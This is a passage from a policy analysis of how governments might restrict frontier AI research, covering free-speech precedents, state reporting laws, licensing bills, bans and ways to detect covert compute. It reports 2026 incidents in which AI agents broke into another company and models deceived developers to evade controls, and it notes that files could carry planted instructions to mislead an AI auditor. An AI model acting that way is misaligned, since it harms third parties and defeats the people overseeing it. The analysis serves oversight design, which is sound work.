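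The majority added that attempts to block scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". They also stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that few people who download it want to discuss it. In his view, Bernstein could have challenged how officials applied the rules to him, but could not have the whole scheme struck down.

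The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and its order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules first, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge. She had ruled for Bernstein before, but in 2003 she held that he no longer had standing to sue.

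The appeals ruling in *Bernstein* is not a precedent, even in California, because the appeals court withdrew its own opinion. A lawyer can still borrow its reasoning. Mark and Scher rightly say that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, but they wrongly attribute this to the government withdrawing the case before the Supreme Court could hear it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and officials told him four of them needed an export licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands in the four states the court covers. The panel did not strike down the export rules, however. It said national security can outweigh the right to publish, but the government would have to show a real harm that the rule would reduce. Because the rules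 had just changed, the panel returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the government could meet that test.

The government loosened its export controls on encryption before any final ruling in these cases, though people often credit the courts. It was under pressure from companies that were losing sales and from programmers who ignored the rules. One of these programmers, Phil Zimmermann, had released a free encryption program in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Companies complied by selling foreigners deliberately weakened versions, which eventually put users at home at risk as well as those abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade encryption, which had become easy to break.

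### A ban on publishing AI methods in the United States

A new training method resembles Snuffle, the encryption method in *Bernstein*, because researchers explain it in a paper and a short program that other researchers read. For this reason, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, particularly in universities, though they think company research may get weaker protection. They expect model weights to get no protection, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although the *Bernstein* ruling was only about source code.

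If they are right, the United States could restrict the release of a finished model much more easily than a paper on how to train it. This suits a rule against short-term risk, because a stolen or published model is dangerous at once, but it makes a rule against long-term risk harder to defend. To ban a publication, the government would have to show that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That test comes from the government's failed attempt in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Any harm from publishing a more efficient optimiser would come years later, when someone used it, probably with other new methods, to train a dangerous model.

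Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that nobody could point to destruction by AI as the government could point to the hydrogen bomb. The break-ins of 2026 give a government lawyer better evidence that models can act dangerously, but they would not help much against a particular paper, because the lawyer would still have to connect the paper's method to a specific and imminent harm.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is an encouraging precedent for regulators. The Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that courts might likewise accept uncertain future harms as grounds for restricting dangerous models. The comparison is weaker for research papers, because the charity was working directly with known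 groups, while a scientist publishes for everyone.

A drafter could improve the odds by requiring review before publication instead of banning publication. The scheme would need clear criteria, a deadline of perhaps a few weeks, quick access to a judge and a rule that the paper may appear unless the government proves its case. Congress would have to pass a new law. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would let an agency claim such a large power under existing laws. The MIRI draft's ban on publishing prohibited research has none of these safeguards, so an American version would have to add them. Even then, a judge may find it hard to assess a training method in time.

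Restricting experiments is legally safer than restricting publication. A limit on training runs regulates what people do with computers, and a court could treat any effect on speech as incidental. The government also has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants, as it did for stem cell and pathogen research. But neither approach stops someone from publishing an idea that took only a whiteboard and a few hours on one chip to develop.

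### Academic freedom in the European Union

European law explicitly protects research. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". This leaves legislators more room than the American rule does, despite its stricter-sounding wording. Under Article 52, the EU may limit a Charter right if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to an objective of general interest.

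A court would therefore ask whether a milder measure could provide the same protection. A permanent ban on publishing anything about training methods would probably fail this test, and might also destroy the essence of the right. A six-month delay for a narrow class of results, with confidential access for safety researchers, would have a better chance. The government could rely on a serious but uncertain risk, without having to show that disaster was imminent.

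The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. A purely national limit on research would instead have to satisfy that country's constitution. Some constitutions are strict, such as Germany's Basic Law, which declares research and teaching free. In the main European judgment on academic freedom, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Hungary had violated Article 13 with conditions that forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna. Article 13's protection is less clear for a company that wants to publish a commercial training method. The company could also invoke the freedom to conduct a business, but the court lets governments limit that freedom more readily.

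### Where AI research stands

Four features help explain why some of these limits held better than others. Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and the nuclear case combines several of them.

| Restriction | Visible equipment | Few practitioners | Clear line | Shared fear of the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | No | Yes | Yes, two named kinds of experiment | Yes, among leading researchers | Most Western scientists complied |
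| Gain-of-function funding limits | Partly, in high-security laboratories | Yes | No | Divided | Funded projects stopped, including some low-risk ones |
| Stem-cell funding limits | No | Yes, at first | Yes, the date of the cell line | No | Output fell, then largely recovered |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partly, but plants could pass as civilian | No, in the Soviet case | No, it depends on purpose | Not enough to restrain Soviet leaders | Secret breach for about 20 years |
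| Nuclear secrecy | Yes | Yes, at first | Mostly | Yes | Slow spread to nine states |
| Cryptography export controls | No | No | Yes, but arbitrary | No | Programmers evaded them, and the government relaxed them |

In frontier AI, only the largest training runs need visible equipment. In this respect, a run on tens of thousands of chips is closer to a uranium plant than to a stem-cell laboratory, while early experiments that fit on a few chips are closer to cryptography research, which needs little visible equipment.

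Scher estimates that AI research has tens of thousands of practitioners, far more than worked in the handful of laboratories studying human embryonic stem cells before 2001. That is too many for a letter from a few respected colleagues to persuade them all, but still few enough for a government to concentrate on the leading companies, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

Rules on AI research can set a clear limit on compute, because an inspector can count operations as easily as a grant officer could check the date of a cell line. Limits on ideas are much less clear. The methods most important for long-term risk are covered by phrases such as "materially advance", and the tuberculosis projects show what can happen when officials have to apply such wording to real work.

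Shared fear is the feature most open to change. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get round a restriction most where the field is exciting, other money is available and researchers reject the reason for the limit. AI already meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third, since some researchers want a halt while others regard AI as a normal technology whose harms society can manage after release. The Asilomar scientists were competing for discoveries, but none had investors waiting for the next product. A similar pause in AI would require the leading companies to fear the results of their research more than losing their place to a rival.

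## Choosing between reporting, review, licensing and bans

A government that doubts AI companies will pause their research voluntarily can require developers to report what they do, have boards review projects before they start, require a licence, or ban the work. The lighter measures are easier to pass into law, but developers can also satisfy them much more easily without changing their research.

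### Reporting

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It is a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started to. Developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year have extra duties:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it has to cover the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models.
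- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule.

The summaries are confidential. Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, notes that they are exempt from California's public records law.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it also writes the framework, so it can limit its liability by making few promises or vague ones. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case.

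The break-ins of summer 2026 exposed a bigger gap in SB 53. The law requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into another company but injured nobody, so those provisions don't cover the break-in. California could invoke a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it would have to show that the deception was evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, lists almost the same incidents without the injury requirement, and California could copy that with a short amendment.

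New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, but it applies only from 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, which is negligible for a frontier company.

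A shorter deadline helps less than it seems to, because it runs only from when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, well within either state's limit, but it had missed warning signs for weeks. A duty to monitor tests would have helped more. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which is the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

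Reporting can still lower short-term risk, since one company's disclosure may lead others to look for the same fault. Anthropic found its own break-ins that way. Reporting does not directly reduce long-term risk, because a developer can report a dramatic improvement in training methods and carry on. It could at least give officials figures they lack, most importantly the share of a company's research that AI now does. Neither state's law requires companies to report that figure. New York might eventually require it, since its law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

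### Review boards

China requires ethics review of some AI research before it begins. Trial measures issued by the science ministry and nine other bodies took effect in December 2023. They require any university, institute or company that does ethically sensitive work in AI to set up a committee of at least seven people. The committee normally decides within 30 days and reviews approved projects at least once a year. Outside experts must also review certain riskier work, which includes algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions, and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. Officials can stop a project that breaks the rules and withdraw its public funding. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other agencies asked for comments on a version specific to AI, with shared local centres that could review projects for organisations without their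 own committee.

Review of this kind applies to small experiments that no compute threshold would catch, but the trigger is social and ethical risk. A committee would probably treat a more efficient optimiser as harmless mathematics, although the optimiser might matter more for long-term risk than anything on the list. The institution that wants the results also appoints the committee. Researchers can fake the paperwork too. A Chinese court found that the team of He Jiankui, the biologist behind the gene-edited babies of 2018, had forged its ethics approval.

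Under the U.S. federal rules for human-subjects boards, which Yampolskiy and Fox took as their model, a board should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of the research. A board that followed these rules would have to ignore the long-term danger that Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind. It might not review an AI project at all, since training a network on public text often involves no human subjects.

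Stanford University's AI institute required researchers to discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before it released their grants. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their project's design. That is a decent result for an inexpensive procedure, but it relies on the power to withhold grants, which no one has over a frontier developer that pays for its own research.

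The burden of a 30-day review would fall mainly on universities. The review would take several times as long as many small experiments, and researchers who try dozens of ideas a year could not wait a month for each. A board could instead approve a whole programme once a year and ask researchers to report surprises, such as a method that halves the compute needed for training. Reviewers would then not have to predict which experiments will produce surprises, which few people can do.

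### Licences and inspectors

Three bills in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would let the government block dangerous AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills as they stood on 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
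|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests or audits | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | Official approval of each advanced model | Safety standards set by the government |
| When the main check applies | Periodically, on the developer's whole framework (July version) | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
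| Strongest power | Suspend a model's development or deployment (July version) | Refuse to approve a release | Halt a model, or limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the purest example of licensing, so it regulates research the least. A developer could train a model and use it internally for a year without ever applying for approval. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) treats a June 2026 export-control order on an Anthropic model as licensing in practice. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

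The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply earlier, before a model is released. The July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly audit, and use its own risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, and a licensed independent organisation would also assess whether its precautions are good enough. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

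Under the July text, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted method for comparing the two. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether the evidence in one risk report supported its conclusion, and that disagreement was only about risk, not benefits.

The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which looks like a drafting mistake, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a given model. If g is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without being covered by the Act.

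#### Who is competent to check?

A common objection to all three bills is that officials don't understand the technology well enough to judge it. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had a budget of about $15 million. The Great American AI Act, the long draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that how well a requirement to test before release works depends on the agency's staff and tools.

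Supporters of independent testers would rather not depend on the agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would keep up where fixed rules would not. Competition can also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Under the July text, a tester could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had warned about the problem. This gives testers a real incentive to be strict, but the penalty applies only after something has gone wrong.

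Government evaluators seem a better choice than private ones because there are so few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that at this scale the government could test faster and more independently than a new private industry. A budget of $100 million would provide $20 million for each laboratory. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may grow too friendly with its staff, as bank examiners sometimes have, so an agency should rotate them.

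#### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three whose main test comes before internal deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had asked the Senate for such a check in September, in a letter that Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups also signed. The groups wanted binding standards and independent evaluation of models before developers use them "both internally and externally". The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover harms that criminal laws miss because they require intent, and Hugging Face would be an obvious plaintiff in a case like that of July 2026. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that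 poses a serious and immediate danger.

The important clause for long-term risk lets CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to development. A limit on capabilities is hard to obey because a developer might have to train a model to find out that it breaks the limit, and then lock it away. Inputs such as compute and spending are easier to count, but limiting them doesn't limit improvements in methods. Training compute now grows about fivefold a year, so if methods improve threefold a year, the combined growth is 15-fold. If CAISI let compute only double each year, combined growth would fall to sixfold. But if AI then sped up research so that methods improved eightfold a year, combined growth would rise to 16-fold while every company still obeyed the limit.

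CAISI would therefore need some control over methods too. The draft would let it require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. At the rates above, in 18 months training compute grows about 11-fold and methods become about five times as efficient. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the limits on growth would begin in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be replacing the best human AI researchers before then.

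#### Whom a licence protects

Licensing tends to favour companies that already have a licence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in the early debate, and when a business asks for a licence requirement, people may suspect that it wants fewer competitors. High thresholds protect most small firms, but a firm about to cross one would have to wait for approval while its established rivals already had evaluators on site. A fixed deadline for each decision or free government testing would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

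Anthropic's draft bill drew the opposite complaint, that it was too weak. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluated, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

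Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had promoted openly since June. The Next Web later reported that the company would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. The limit on the government's power to "imminent" dangers may matter more. That limit suits an emergency, but a better training method or an automated research team is not an imminent danger, so the government could not use this power against long-term risk.

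### Bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

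Supporters of a ban reason that no test or licence condition will be good enough for a system that can outwit its testers. Opponents mostly don't dispute that such a system would be dangerous. McGinnis expected rivals to build it despite a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer to work on defences that are effective regardless of who has the technology.

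Automated AI research may be a better target than superintelligence, because the dangerous activity is already under way and a handful of companies do most of it. In the earlier illustration, with AI quadrupling research effort and 30% of research out of reach, the limit on training compute lasted 2.1 years with no ban and 3.7 years with a ban on nearly all frontier research. If the ban covers only automation and people may keep working as before, effort at home stays at 0.7 of the original world total, while effort abroad rises to 1.2. The total is 1.9, its square root is 1.38, and the limit lasts 3.0 years. On these assumptions, with full compliance at home, the narrower ban achieves more than half of the broader ban's delay without putting any human researcher out of work.

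It is hard to decide how much help from AI is too much, because nearly every programmer at a frontier company uses it. A rule could require a person to approve each training experiment, but people could easily click "approve" without examining the experiment. If a company's agents propose 10,000 experiments a day and a proper review of each takes ten minutes, the company would need about 1,700 hours of review a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. It would have to hire them or run fewer experiments. Either would slow it down, which is the purpose of the rule, so a rule that ten reviewers could satisfy would not work.

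A ban on automated AI research is harder to accept because safety research may need automation too. OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated researcher to work on alignment, because it thought people alone would not solve the problem in time. A ban that covered this work would give people more time to solve alignment but rule out one of the plans for using that time. If alignment were exempt, developers could label capabilities research as alignment and have thousands of agents do it. Someone who thinks automated alignment research is the main hope should probably oppose a full ban and support strict oversight. A ban would matter much less to someone who doubts that people could check the results of that research.

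### A small laboratory and a frontier company

A hypothetical American laboratory has 50 staff, $5 million in revenue and a $40 million annual budget. It invents training methods, and its largest training run took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It buys access to another company's model to write and run its experiments. The example also includes a frontier company with $30 billion in annual revenue, which spends $40 billion a year on AI, trains models with more than 10^26 FLOP and uses an unreleased model for its own research.

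| Instrument | 50-person laboratory | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No duties | Publishes a framework and reports incidents; sends California summaries of internal risk |
| Review on the Chinese model | Needs a committee if its work counts as ethically sensitive | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | No duties | Yearly audit and a licensed independent assessor |
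| MONITOR Act | Probably nothing, as its models are not advanced enough | Needs approval for each release, but not for internal use |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably nothing, for the same reason | Evaluators on site, tests before internal use, possible limits on growth |
| National ban modelled on the MIRI draft | Cannot repeat its largest run without approval, and may have to stop its main line of research | Cannot start a new frontier run |

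SB 53 costs the frontier company little. The maximum fine for one violation is about 18 minutes of its revenue. On-site evaluators would be a serious intrusion, but they are the first measure in the table likely to catch a badly sealed test.

Only review or a ban would cover the small laboratory, so reporting and licensing would miss it even if it found a method that halved everyone's training costs. This gap is reasonable as long as the regulator is aware of it, because it leaves thousands of harmless groups alone. Licensing could still limit the laboratory indirectly, since it rents its automated researcher from a frontier company whose licence could restrict what customers do with the model.

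The result changes if the laboratory is rich but has no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars and said that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. If the imaginary laboratory had $2 billion from investors, no revenue and a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would require it to report critical incidents. It would not have to give California a framework or summaries of internal risk, because those duties depend on revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not require a framework either, however much the laboratory spent. Companies earn revenue mostly by releasing something, so a revenue test makes duties depend on release again, in a law meant to apply earlier. Changing one word of the FRONTIER Act would fix this, so that a developer counts as large if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test, instead of both.

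## Detecting research that leaves little trace

A licence or a ban works only if the authority can find out who is ignoring it, and that depends largely on how much compute the research takes. Suppose that H100s run at 40% of their rated speed, a realistic rate for training. Eight of them would then finish a project of 10^21 FLOP in under four days, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's study took less compute than that. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would keep sixteen H100s busy for about five years. (The MIRI draft's figure of two years assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.)

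Finishing 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 325 H100s, and finishing 10^26 takes about 32,500. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would use more chips. An authority can therefore find the largest training runs by looking for the buildings that house the chips, but it has to find small experiments through people and records.

### What satellites and electricity meters can find

The most visible sign of a hidden data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this sign fades as the site gets smaller:

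- About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers, but fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings of that size have even one cooling tower, so the site looks odd from above.
- About 1,000 need only the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets use.
- About 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

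Ten thousand H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Satellites can therefore reliably detect runs of that length only at about 30 times the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run at the limit would need 325 chips, which would fit in four containers.

A government can hide a much larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so the site would not have to use the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a site of this size could work under water, but that satellites would probably spot it during construction. A mine is a more likely hiding place, because builders can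 pass off the construction as mining and technicians can get in to make repairs.

The authority can also count chips. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. Suppliers' records would help, since data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). But no count will be good enough to find small laboratories. Even if only one chip in 10,000 were missing, that would be about 2,000 chips, enough for 250 groups with eight each.

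### Who might break the rule

Scher considers three kinds of violator:

- a state that runs a secret programme, perhaps in a secret data centre
- an established AI company that the authority already knows, with great technical skill and a general habit of obeying the law
- academics and others with few resources, perhaps acting out of conviction, who would make slow progress unless they found a new paradigm.

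The authority knows where the company is and only has to check what it is doing, but may not know that the other projects exist. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, some of which help prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Group | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering are ready |
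| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed statements, review before publication | Signed statements are ready; automated code review needs development |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Mostly needs development |
| Stopping the spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data | Companies have security, but probably not enough to stop a well-resourced state |

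Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Their owners could use them to run experiments and the AI models that plan those experiments, and none of the checks on declared chips would apply. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find such projects.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower programme works roughly like this:

1. An insider reports the project through a secure channel, anonymously if they wish, perhaps through a lawyer.
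2. Staff compare the report with other evidence, such as chip purchases or hiring.
3. If the report holds up, investigators question people and search the site.
4. If the violator pays a fine, the insider gets a share.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends similar rewards for AI whistleblowers. Money helped motivate 27% of the whistleblowers studied, although rewards were rarely available. At least 87% had moral reasons, and 57–67% suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker took their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who kept quiet.

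A share of the fine is worth little if the fine is small. If the fine were $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, the insider would get $100,000 to $300,000. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A foreign government or a group with no money might never pay a fine. A guaranteed minimum reward from public funds would solve both problems.

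Insiders also need legal protection, which is patchy in the United States. SB 53 protects warnings about safety only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

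Even the Grassley standard might not cover someone who reports a secret project on training methods, because the danger from a better optimiser is neither specific nor close. A research rule should therefore protect anyone who reports a breach of the rule, even if they cannot show a danger.

Whistleblowing can also be slow. Beri and Baker found that continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the cases where they could establish an end date. The compute limit in the earlier illustration lasted only 4.2 years without a ban, so a secret project that ran for three years could do much of its damage before anyone stopped it. Most of the whistleblowers spoke up within a year of finding out, but half of them first told someone inside the organisation. A well-known outside office with enough staff to follow up reports might save some of that time.

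Scher suggests also having five or more employees from different divisions of each declared company regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no restricted research, which would take little effort. A determined company could choose its signatories carefully, but it would have to find several people willing to lie to the authority.

### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies can start with a list of researchers. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the publications for six leading models and got 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists, and think only hundreds of these people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The shorter list would miss academics who invent methods on a few chips. A list of conference attendees would include tens of thousands of people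 who will never do restricted research.

The agency would then look for changes, such as someone on the list leaving a job without taking another, or a small company suddenly renting chips and hiring several people from the list. Investigators could interview those people and their colleagues, then ask a judge for a warrant if the answers didn't make sense. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

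Researchers may also reveal secret work by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Regulators would learn little from similar silence at today's AI companies, which already keep many of their methods secret, but it might still be a clue if a prominent academic stopped publishing.

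A project is harder to find when the authority doesn't know whom to suspect. Rogue researchers may publish their results out of conviction, so the authority should read the literature. A state would be more careful to hide its programme. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. Polygraphs are a poor substitute for human sources. The CIA tests all its staff with them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

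### How many people penalties would deter

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. He has no data for this and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The guess seems reasonable for companies, which could lose investors and whose executives don't want to go to prison. It is less convincing for people who think the ban is wrong, and a state's penalties would not deter researchers hired by that state to break the ban.

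Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If a group with eight chips has almost no chance of getting caught, a longer sentence may do little to deter it. The people who continued the research would also tend to be the best at hiding, so the authority should expect to find a smaller share of them than its tests on ordinary researchers suggest.

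### Reviewing code without handing it over

Scher favours automated review for declared companies, in which an AI would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to inspectors. An inspector might learn that one file contains a new training algorithm, for example, without seeing the rest of the code. Companies already use AI to look for bugs, so much of the technology exists, but there is not yet a way to prove to an outsider that the AI saw everything and that nobody fooled it.

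Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a prototype that tackles part of this problem:

1. The company's computer takes a digital fingerprint of every file, so nobody can change a file during the audit without the auditor noticing.
2. An AI auditor runs in secure hardware that the company cannot tamper with. It can open and search the files.
3. The inspector sends it up to about 40 questions, which it answers only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
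4. Both sides get a signed record that ties the answers to the files.

With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so an inspector could extract only about 80 bits in a session, far too little to copy a program or a set of weights. It may still be enough to learn a trade secret, because a single "true" can confirm that a company uses a certain technique. The authority would have to control what the inspector asks as well as the number of questions.

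Rowstron tested the prototype on the code for 21 published computer science papers. When he paired each program with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the prototype found every mismatch. But 18 of its 63 answers to three vaguer questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, differed from its answers in the first test, even though the code was the same. Whether a project counts as restricted research is likely to be a vague question too.

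The prototype only simulated the secure hardware, and it sent parts of the code to an outside company's model for analysis. The company being audited could plant instructions in its files to mislead the auditor, though this would leave signed evidence. The fingerprints cover only the files that the company supplies, so the audit could miss a secret project on another server. Automated review is promising, but for now resident auditors would be harder to deceive because they can walk around and ask questions.

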